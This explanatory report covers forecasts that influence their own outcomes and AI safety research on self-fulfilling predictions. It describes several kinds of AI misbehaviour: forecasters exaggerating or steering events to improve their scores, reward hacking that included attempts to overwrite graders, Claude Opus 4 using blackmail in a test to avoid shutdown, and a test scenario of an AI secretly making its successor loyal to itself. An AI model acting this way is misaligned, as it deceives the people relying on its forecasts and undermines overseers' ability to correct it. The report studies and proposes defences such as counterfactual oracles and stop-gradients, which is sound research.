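| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecaster who reports that a bank is certain to fail gets the best score, despite overstating the risk by 20 points. The forecast raises the bank's chance of failing to 80%, from 60% under an honest forecast, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Out of a hundred such banks, about twenty more would fail. The logarithmic score limits the exaggeration because it gives an infinite penalty for calling an event certain when it doesn't happen, but the best report is still about 82% for a true probability of 71%.

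For the outbreak with R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the expected Brier score is 0.9 − 2.3p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 0.575, close to the honest forecast of 0.6. Understating the danger slightly leads people to take fewer precautions, which raises the true probability to 0.6125, but it improves the score by only about 0.001. Misstating the risk improves the score less here than in the bank example because the outbreak's probability moves away from the forecast, while the bank's risk moves towards it.

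The best report depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. If the strength is 0.25 for the bank instead of 0.5, the honest forecast is 0.4 and the best report is 0.35, which again improves the score by about 0.001 and makes the bank slightly safer. In all these examples, the forecaster gains by moving the true probability away from one half. When the true probability rises linearly with the forecast and the slope is above 0.5, the best report is always 0 or 1.

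Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. The table shows the Brier scores for this example.

| Published forecast | Probability of a bank run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. A forecaster who cares only about the score would report 100%, and so ruin the bank, because that forecast scores 0.024 better than the best low forecast.

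### Can a different scoring rule prevent this?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under broad assumptions, when a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, though the error is not always large. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most half the feedback strength, so a strength of 0.2 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points.

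They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random response functions. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. But the simulated forecasts influenced outcomes more strongly than the Swiss referendum polls did. The researchers' fitted line implies an average feedback strength of about 0.56, compared with less than 0.2 for the polls.

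For yes-or-no questions, a different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided that the designer knows a limit on the feedback strength. Let G(p) be the average reward of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p, with higher rewards being better. Its slope, G′, measures the gain from making the event more likely, and its curvature, G″, measures how much misreporting costs. If the best report lies between 0 and 1, it satisfies

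p − R(p) = R′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p),

where R′ is the feedback strength. Under the Brier score, the last fraction is p − ½. If G is an exponential curve, e^(Kp), the fraction is 1/K everywhere, so a large K keeps the error small. With K = 50 and a feedback strength of 0.5, the report is off by at most one percentage point.

However, the same rule penalizes a small error near two-thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as an equal error near one half. An AI system trained with it might become very good at questions with answers near two-thirds and poor at those with answers near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. The rule also still rewards the forecaster for choosing the highest or lowest forecast when several would come true.

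With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. A forecast with two outcomes can only move up or down, so a penalty that rises steeply in one direction is enough to keep the error small. A third outcome lets the forecaster also shift probability between outcomes in directions where the penalty hardly rises. Weak influence still limits the error, and a designer who knew the actual response function might be able to reduce it further.

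### The Predict-O-Matic

AI safety researchers discussed this problem before Oesterheld and colleagues measured it. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", which LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* dates to October 2019, imagines a machine built to make accurate predictions. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes the story's main warnings. People trade and vote according to the machine's answers, so many answers come true, and the machine may then push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. One character fears that it could bring about a lasting tyranny, because that would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

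The story also describes a second danger, in which part of the machine starts to plan. Its answers are useful enough that training preserves it, and it can then make some predictions slightly worse for its own purposes. Safety researchers call the first danger an outer alignment failure, because the score rewards the wrong behaviour. The second is an inner alignment failure, because the system has acquired a different aim even though the score may reward the right behaviour.

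The story is a thought experiment, and the real cases collected beside it involve people and institutions. In one, governments imposed permanent surnames, partly to make people easier to identify and tax. This made populations easier to predict, but officials wanted tax revenue rather than more accurate forecasts.

### Programs that learned to shift their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when a program in training would learn to benefit from influencing outcomes. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the program behaves as if it didn't.

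In their first test, a program predicted two random numbers in each round. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But if the program guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. The program could therefore accept a larger error now to make its next task easier. In the second test, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always added half a point to the current reward but took a full point off the next one. The researchers trained the program on the current reward only, so it should have defected every time.

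Ordinary training almost never led to the long-term strategy in either test. That changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to make their own later rounds easier scored better, so they were copied more often. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

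Even without this selection, a short-sighted reward was not a complete safeguard. A program trained with Q-learning, a common method, kept cooperating in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last move, so the high rewards from cooperating tended to arrive while it was cooperating again, and Q-learning attributed them to the current move instead of the previous one.

The third experiment simulated a news site. The researchers programmed its readers to become more interested in a topic whenever they saw an article about it, and to visit less if they disliked the top article. Selection improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. The audience usually ended up with only one type of reader. Because the researchers chose how readers would react, the experiment shows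 that selection can strengthen this kind of feedback loop, but it doesn't show that real readers behave this way.

The results matter because developers also select between models. A company that tries several forecasters in public and keeps the one with the best record is running the same kind of outer loop. If one forecaster makes predictions that would have been wrong but tend to come true because people believe them, its record will look better, and the company may keep it without knowing what improved the record.

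### Which kinds of training reward influence?

Suppose an agency has published 0.6 for the invented banks and 60% of them have failed. A program that searches those records for the best-scoring forecast will find 0.6. A forecast of 1 would have scored worse, at 0.40, because the outcomes are already recorded and changing the forecast can't add more failures. This is why retraining settled on the honest forecast for these banks. A program can find that publishing 1 scores better only if its training compares banks that received different published forecasts.

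| Training material | Can the forecast change the result used to score it? | Does training reward influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Past text, or questions whose answers are already known | No | No |
| Open questions, with forecasts kept private until they are settled | No | No |
| Open questions, with published forecasts | Yes | Only if training compares the results of different published forecasts |
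| Clicks, ratings or other responses to the system's own output | Yes | Often, especially if training counts later responses |

Much of the training behind AI forecasters belongs in the first row. Language models learn from text that people have already written, and companies can then train them further on questions with known answers. In November 2026, three co-founders of xAI launched Epochal. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026), its first product lets AI agents practise forecasting on a web archive covering nearly 30 years, without knowing what happened next. In one example, the agent is placed at the end of 1995 and asked about a computer beating a chess champion. Nothing the agent writes can affect Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the response function is flat.

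Many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training strengthens the ones that earn higher rewards. This creates no reward for influence either if the questions are already resolved. If they are still open, the effect depends on how the forecasts are published and scored. Suppose a developer generates sixteen forecasts for each bank, publishes one and scores all sixteen against the same result. Training then favours whichever forecast was closest to that result, but the comparison can't show that publishing a different forecast would have changed the result.

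If the developer instead publishes one forecast per bank and reinforces those that score best, training does reward influence, but the signal is weak. Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 improves the expected score by 0.01, while individual scores vary far more than that by chance. It would take about 1,800 banks at each of the two forecasts for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Most real forecasts have less influence than this and would need more examples.

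The incentive to change outcomes is most direct for systems that learn from responses to their own output, such as recommenders. An item's position on a page affects how many clicks it gets, and a recommender can gather millions of clicks in a day. Training it on the next click rewards choices that produce that click, and training it on a month of use can also reward changes in what users want, even if no one intended that.

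### What could a model learn from fixed data?

Training on fixed data doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes, but that doesn't settle how the model will behave afterwards. It could have learned to estimate how likely an event is, or to produce whatever number will get the best score. The two habits give the same answers on past questions, but for a public forecast about the invented bank, the first gives 0.6 and the second gives 1. Nobody can tell from the training record which habit the model learned, just as nobody could tell from a million exam results how much influence forecasts had if they always matched pupils' past work.

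A program that does nothing but forecast is more likely to ignore how readers might react, because no training example would have rewarded it for considering their reactions. There is less reason to expect this of a general language model. Its training data includes accounts of bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, its developers have trained it to plan and complete tasks, and a user may tell it that a Brier score will decide its ranking. If it can also send messages or trade, it can affect the outcome in ways other than publishing a forecast.

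An AI system can reason about its influence on an outcome without steering it. An honest forecaster can arrive at 0.6 for the bank only by accounting for readers' reactions. If publishing either 10% or 90% would make that forecast accurate, even an honest forecaster has to choose one.

To steer outcomes, a system also has to predict what would happen under each figure it might publish, which is harder than ordinary forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought the systems trailed the best human forecasters on such questions. Judging cause and effect is harder still, because a condition can be a sign of trouble without causing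 it. The institute is testing this skill in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have caught up with all but the very best human forecasters on ordinary questions. AFP reported in October, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that they took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. It was the first time an AI had won the seasonal contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places shortly before the contest ended.

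Other comparisons show a similar level of skill.

| Comparison | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench index, autumn 2026 | 68.9 for superforecasters; 62.8 for ordinary forecasters | 68.8 for the best specialised systems; just over 61 for standard language models |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | Ten professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question | The ten best bots, in a statistical tie |

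The first row comes from Harford (2026), *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. A perfect forecaster would score 100 on the index, and one who always said 50% would score 50. A score of 69 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10. The superforecasters answered questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty. The second row, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares people and bots more directly. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but a year earlier the professionals' lead had been 20 points.

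Companies often get these results without training a model from scratch. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster is usually a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long search for evidence. Alexander asked FutureSearch's forecaster about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. It estimated a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system from Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%.

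Whether such a forecast can change its outcome depends on who reads it. If the project's backers see the 7% and withdraw their money, the low forecast helps to make itself come true. But the outcome won't be known until 2040, so no model trained in 2026 can be rewarded for that influence.

Some AI forecasters already move prices that other people treat as forecasts. Preseen's system turned $35 into $2 million by trading on Kalshi for seven months, according to its founder, and Alexander believes the claim. A system trained on trading profits instead of accuracy would also have a human bettor's incentive to cause the events it bet on. Automated forecasts could also influence decisions about grants and policy, where Alexander suggests that people who work on AI safety would be quick to use them.

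Harford worries that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that powerful companies control the systems that make them. A company could publish a slanted forecast for its own benefit, whether or not training had rewarded the model for changing outcomes.

### Have AI systems steered events to be right?

Krueger and colleagues observed simple programs learning to change their own data, but the programs did not plan and ran only in a simulation. Oesterheld and colleagues calculated what a perfectly informed forecaster would gain, and did not test a deployed AI system. Neither study is evidence that a real forecaster has deliberately changed events to improve its accuracy. Recommender systems do change what people click, but a click caused by an item's prominent position doesn't show that the system was trying to make its prediction come true.

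A developer could test for steering by telling a model that one forecast will stay private and another will be public. A difference between the two answers would not prove steering, because an honest forecaster would give 0.3 in private and 0.6 in public for the invented bank. A public forecast close to 1 would suggest steering, but to recognise it the developer would need a good independent estimate of how depositors respond.

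## Do published predictions about AI help to bring about what they predict?

Predictions about AI can influence AI systems directly, through training text. Developers train language models on text that includes descriptions of how AI systems will behave, and the models may then behave as described. Predictions can also change what investors, officials and developers do, just as a forecast that a bank will fail can change what its depositors do. Researchers have tested the effect of training text in experiments, but the evidence for effects through people consists of one market reaction and a few anecdotes.

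### How a model could learn from forecasts about AI

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of documents. To do this well it has to imitate many kinds of people and characters, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains. Developers then use *post-training* to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, solves problems and avoids harm. If the assistant meets a situation that post-training didn't cover, it may do what an AI typically does in the documents it learned from, which include many stories and warnings about an AI that resists being switched off.

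The DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner set out this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). An AI system is *misaligned* if it acts against the intentions of its builders or users. Turner has called the idea "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. For this kind of influence, a forecast counts as public if it is in the training data, even if no human reads it.

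Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the idea at Anthropic in January 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. The researchers generated one set of documents describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another describing it as never doing so. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it, which makes them fairly close to forecasts.

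After further training on the first set, the largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. After the second set, it fell to 3.5%. Most of the other models changed in the same directions. But realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the test that graded the model's code, and left only slight increases in milder reward hacking. The training was also very concentrated, with about 90 to 150 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) on this one subject.

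### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models trained from the start on different text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, about 9% of the total. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% invented news articles, research papers and stories added. AI systems misbehaved in the invented texts given to one model and behaved well in those given to the other.

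The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations from about two-thirds of the scenarios.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
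|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of good behaviour had a much larger effect than descriptions of bad behaviour. Extra descriptions of bad behaviour made no difference on questions without matching documents. Even on questions with matching documents, the model chose the misaligned action only about half the time.

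The second row is better evidence that existing text does harm, because the researchers removed real documents instead of adding invented ones. But the filter caught nearly all discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from predictions of misbehaviour.

All four models went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra examples of misbehaviour also did better than the ordinary one, so the harm from those examples did not last through post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out. However, a post about *Alignment Pretraining* reports that models drifted back towards their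 earlier rates after further training on harmless material, so post-training may have suppressed some tendencies without removing them.

These models were far smaller than leading ones, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each. The tests also closely resembled the training text. For each question with matching documents, about 2,800 documents showed the aligned choice and as many showed the misaligned one. The other questions had no matching documents, but they were still short dilemmas about AI safety in the same two-choice format.

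### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test of some of the same documents on a larger model. The company trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning, but not in safety.

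On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were narrower than among the smaller models. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents did not differ consistently in their effects, and on one test the model trained on misbehaviour did better. When the models carried out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. In conversation, models trained on either set of documents behaved as well as or better than a model trained on neither, so raising the subject of AI safety may have mattered more than how the AI in the documents behaved. OpenAI cautions that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that adding the documents earlier might have had more effect.

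In a test using a fictional scenario, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training a model on documents about the company's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI systems. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents were unrelated to the test. In a separate experiment, models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning continued to behave better throughout it.

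Anthropic also thinks fiction helped to cause the blackmail. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying that the model most likely learned such behaviour "through science fiction stories". This is an inference rather than an experimental result. Anthropic found that a scaled-down version of its post-training barely changed the rate of misbehaviour, which suggests the problem began in pretraining. But the model could also have learned blackmail from the many human blackmailers in its pretraining text, and the success of training on stories about well-behaved AIs doesn't show that stories about malicious AIs caused the problem.

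*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* helps explain why the effect lasts in some experiments and disappears in others. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both rules selected the same crew.

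In new cases where the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Text about AI in a model's training data therefore seems to matter most when later training does not determine the model's motives.

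The same researchers found that documents describing a rule worked less well if they contained no examples of an AI following it. Most forecasts about AI contain few such examples, so they may have less influence than the documents in these experiments. However, the main tests used a single invented setting, and AI companies may have better methods.

### Can one essay change a model?

In 2025, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research and develop goals their makers did not intend. Some readers objected that publishing the scenario could teach future models to act it out.

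AI Futures Project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean". It also argued that companies could filter their training data if the effect proved serious.

A single essay probably has little effect by itself. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of text about misbehaving AI during the main stage of pretraining, and even this had only a small effect. A long scenario of 40,000 tokens would have to appear 125,000 times to match that amount. But the filtering experiment suggests that thousands of stories, papers and warnings may have a substantial combined effect.

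The claim that post-training matters more has mixed support. It fits OpenAI's results and the ship experiment, but in Tice and colleagues' models, the advantage from training on text about well-behaved AI persisted after post-training. Text about a named model, such as the documents about Claude's reward hacking, may also have more influence than text about AI in general, since a later model might identify with the named one.

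### Did an essay move share prices in February 2026?

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah as if looking back from 2028. According to Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026), the essay described a scenario in which AI exceeded expectations, unemployment reached 10% and the S&P 500 index of American shares fell 38% from a peak in late 2026. The essay was closer to a conditional projection than a forecast, because Citrini did not present the scenario as the most likely outcome.

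The S&P 500 fell 1% the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". But *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) and the day's *Stock Market Update* reported a lot of other news.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Other news that could explain it |
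|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 16.4% | A disappointing drug trial |
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic said Claude could help to modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool for finding security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Worries about software companies, and limits on withdrawals at another investment firm, Blue Owl |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | A snowstorm |

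President Trump had also raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15% on the Saturday. Monday was the first New York trading day after both the tariff announcement and the essay, so the timing can't separate their effects. Choe, reporting for the Associated Press, attributed the fall to the tariffs and fear of AI competition, and did not mention the essay. *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization* (Edwards, 2026) reported that contracts on the S&P 500 were down only 0.22% before trading began. Most of the fall therefore came later, which could mean that the essay was still spreading or that investors were reacting to fresh news.

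The same fears had already caused a larger fall in stocks without the essay. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 lost 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm.

The best evidence for the essay's influence is which shares fell. Newsquawk reports that the essay singled out payments, software and private lending, and that all three sectors dropped sharply. Software and private lending were already in trouble, but the tariffs and Anthropic's announcements had little to do with payment companies.

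In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman says the essay may have played a role, even though it contained no news. Investors who don't believe a scenario may still sell because they expect others to sell, as in a bank run. James van Geelen, the founder of Citrini, said the essay "served as a focus point" for people who were already worried, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*.

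This market reaction makes it likely that the essay deepened the fall in some sectors, but not that it caused most of the day's losses. In the essay's scenario, the S&P 500 climbs to 8,000 before the crash, about 17% above its close on 23 February, so the fall took the market further from that path and isn't evidence of a self-fulfilling forecast. Shah said the aim was to prevent the crisis, so the essay would be self-defeating if it succeeded.

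### Did "AI 2027" change any decisions?

*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance told the journalist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario "AI 2027". Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted with annoyance when the scenario's authors later moved their expected dates back. These anecdotes show that officials paid attention, but neither identifies a decision that would have been different without the scenario.

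It is also unclear whether any influence "AI 2027" has had makes its predictions more or less likely to come true. The SE Gyges response argues that many readers took the scenario as a warning about competition with China. If officials sped up American AI development for that reason, they would make the race in the scenario more likely. They might instead slow development down if they took it as a warning about losing control of AI, which would make the predicted disaster less likely. The scenario's writers want a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. But American officials were worried about competing with China long before 2025, so even a decision to speed up would be weak evidence of the scenario's influence.

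There is no good public evidence that "AI 2027" changed how an AI company trains or releases its models. The scenario did have a small, documented effect on safety research, because Tice and colleagues based some of their test questions on it, including one about an AI designing its own successor.

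## What reduces a forecast's influence on its outcome?

Keeping a forecast private removes its influence on the public, but also prevents the public from using it. Governments have tried to limit the influence of public forecasts by delaying them or changing the rules that make people act on them. AI researchers have proposed changing how developers train and score the forecaster.

### Banning polls before an election

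Many countries ban the media from publishing polls shortly before a vote. ESOMAR's *The Freedom to Conduct and Publish Opinion Polls* (2022), a study of 157 countries, found that 46% limited the publication of pre-election polls and another 15% allowed no election polling at all. *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (Frankovic and Jodice, 2024) gives the share of countries with bans as 20% in 1984 and 55% in 2017. The earlier studies covered fewer countries, so some of the change may reflect which countries they included.

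Bans are most common in Latin America (79% of countries) and Europe (65%). About half of those in Latin America last a week or more, compared with fewer than one in five in Europe. Six countries ban publication for at least 30 days, according to Research Live (2023).

Foreign websites make bans on publishing polls easy to avoid. Belgian and Swiss media, for example, have published French exit polls while the French ban was in force. Spain bans the publication of new polls in the five days before an election, but a newspaper in neighbouring Andorra publishes them, and Spaniards have shared the results online disguised as fruit prices at an Andorran market. Parties can also keep commissioning private polls, so a ban leaves campaigns better informed than voters.

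There is little direct evidence that bans on publishing polls protect elections. Ordinary polls seem to change turnout by less than a percentage point, so banning them would prevent little. The case for banning exit polls is stronger, because they can tell people the result before they vote. France solved that problem for its overseas voters by changing their voting day, without adding any limits on what the media could publish.

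Voters lose useful information under a ban. Frankovic and Jodice note that people use polls to vote tactically and that polls can help expose misinformation. If the candidate in third place moves into second during the ban, tactical voters may back the wrong candidate. Bans also restrict free speech, and Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban in 1998. However, ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, accepts that international law allows some limits to keep elections fair.

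### Changing the rules around credit ratings

After the financial crisis, the US Congress tried to reduce the effect of credit rating downgrades on investors' behavior. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. State insurance regulators had already replaced ratings for mortgage-backed securities in 2009 with an outside firm's estimates of losses.

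The economists Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that after the reform, insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage-backed securities than other downgraded assets. This is good evidence that the old rule had caused some of the selling. But the new rule let insurers hold less capital against losses, which left their customers less protected. The loss estimates are also forecasts, so the reform partly replaced one influential forecast with another. Neither change stopped people from using ratings in private contracts.

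The European Union left ratings public but controlled their timing. Under rules adopted in 2013, agencies must announce in advance when they will rate EU governments, and they publish the ratings on Fridays after markets close, so investors have a weekend to think before they trade. An agency can depart from its calendar if it explains why, as S&P did when it downgraded France in October 2025, six weeks early. The calendar's effect is hard to judge because the euro crisis was already easing when the rules were introduced. The calendar may also delay warnings, and investors can bet on a downgrade in the days before a scheduled date.

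### Publishing conditional projections

A forecaster can also publish a separate forecast for each possible response. In the invented city that closes its schools when the forecast reaches 0.5, no single public forecast is correct, but the forecaster can correctly give the chance of an overwhelming outbreak as 0.9 if schools stay open and 0.2 if they close. Both figures stay correct when the city acts on them, as long as closing schools is the only response.

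Stating the assumptions makes a projection easier to check, but it doesn't ensure that readers notice them. The Ebola and Covid projections both came with several scenarios, but the most alarming figures became famous. Offering several scenarios also leaves the public without a simple answer, because someone still has to judge which one is most likely.

### Withholding some forecasts to measure influence

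A forecaster with many similar cases can measure the influence of its forecasts by withholding some at random. Suppose a rating agency calculates a forecast for every bank but publishes only half of the forecasts. If 60% of the banks with published forecasts fail and 30% of the others do, publication has doubled the risk. To measure the feedback strength, meaning how much outcomes change with the published figure, the agency can instead raise some figures slightly, lower others, and compare the outcomes.

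Large effects can be detected with small groups. If the failure rates are 30% and 60%, 20 banks in each group are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. If publication raises a 50% risk by only two percentage points, reaching the same threshold takes about 5,000 banks in each group. The operator also has to repeat the test periodically, because people's reactions change as they come to trust or distrust the forecasts.

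Withholding forecasts to test their effect may harm the people who don't receive them. If Wisconsin's high-risk label raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, withholding it from 1,000 pupils near the cutoff would mean about 48 fewer graduating on time. If the label had no effect, withholding it would do no harm, but the schools can't know that before the test. If the operator changes the published figures instead, some people receive a forecast that the operator believes is wrong.

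This method doesn't work for a single national election, because there is only one outcome. It also fails if a withheld forecast leaks, or if depositors at one bank react to a warning about another.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Withheld forecasts can also be used to train an AI system. In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which gains nothing from influencing its readers. It works as follows:

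1. Someone asks a question that an automated system will be able to check, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is called an *erasure*.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automated system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

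The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. For the invented bank, that is the private figure of 0.3, which is no longer correct once people read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke compared hidden and public forecasts using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. A public forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The correct public forecast for that company was 10.5, the fixed point at which the forecast and the resulting profit are equal. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. The test shows what the network learned to predict, but the network was too simple to try to manipulate anyone, so the test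 doesn't show that a capable system would be safe.

The design assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automated scoring and maximizes only its reward for the current question. A participant in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* warns that the second condition may be hard to guarantee. Other oracles can also defeat the design. If people ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is erased, the first will predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The same problem could arise if two companies hide their oracles' answers at different times.

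Erasures are a drawback when the answer matters, because people must sometimes go without a warning and carry on as if they had never asked. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids real erasures by having the oracle simulate them in its model of the world. Its answers then depend on how well that model describes a world without those answers.

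### Removing the reward for influence

Adjusted scoring rules can keep a forecaster close to a fixed point on yes-or-no questions, but not in general when there are more outcomes. Another approach changes what the forecaster learns from its score. Neural networks learn from a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in their settings would change the error. When forecasts influence outcomes, the gradient of the expected Brier score has two parts:

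2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p),

where R′(p) is the feedback strength. The first part measures how far the forecast is from the resulting probability. The second comes from the forecast's influence on the outcome. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to ignore the second part during training.

For the invented bank, the first part is zero at 0.6, so training with a stop-gradient settles there. The second part is −0.1 at that point, so ordinary training would push the forecast higher to reduce the error. A stop-gradient makes a difference only when training can trace a forecast's effect on the outcome, for example through a simulation of how depositors respond.

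Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, but that they don't choose the fixed point with the best score. In their bank-run example, which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, training that starts at 30% and takes small steps settles at 10%, while training that starts at 70% settles at 90%. The forecaster has no incentive to cause a bank run, but it may cause one because of where its training began.

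A stop-gradient also can't prevent a company from favouring an influential model when it chooses between finished ones by their public records.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Conditional forecasts, which cover each action a decision-maker could take, seem to remove the problem of influence. But only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked, so a predictor can lie about one action to steer the decision towards another that is easier to predict.

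*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposed a solution, and its 2025 conference version illustrates the problem with an intensive care unit. Some patients have a 90% risk of death, which extra care would cut to 20%. With a single forecast, the hospital gives extra care only if the predicted risk is above 70%. If it instead has a conditional forecast for each option, it chooses the option with the lower predicted risk.

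| Forecast | What the hospital does | Actual risk of death | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single forecast of 70% | No extra care | 90% | 0.13 |
| Honest: 90% without extra care, 20% with it | Extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
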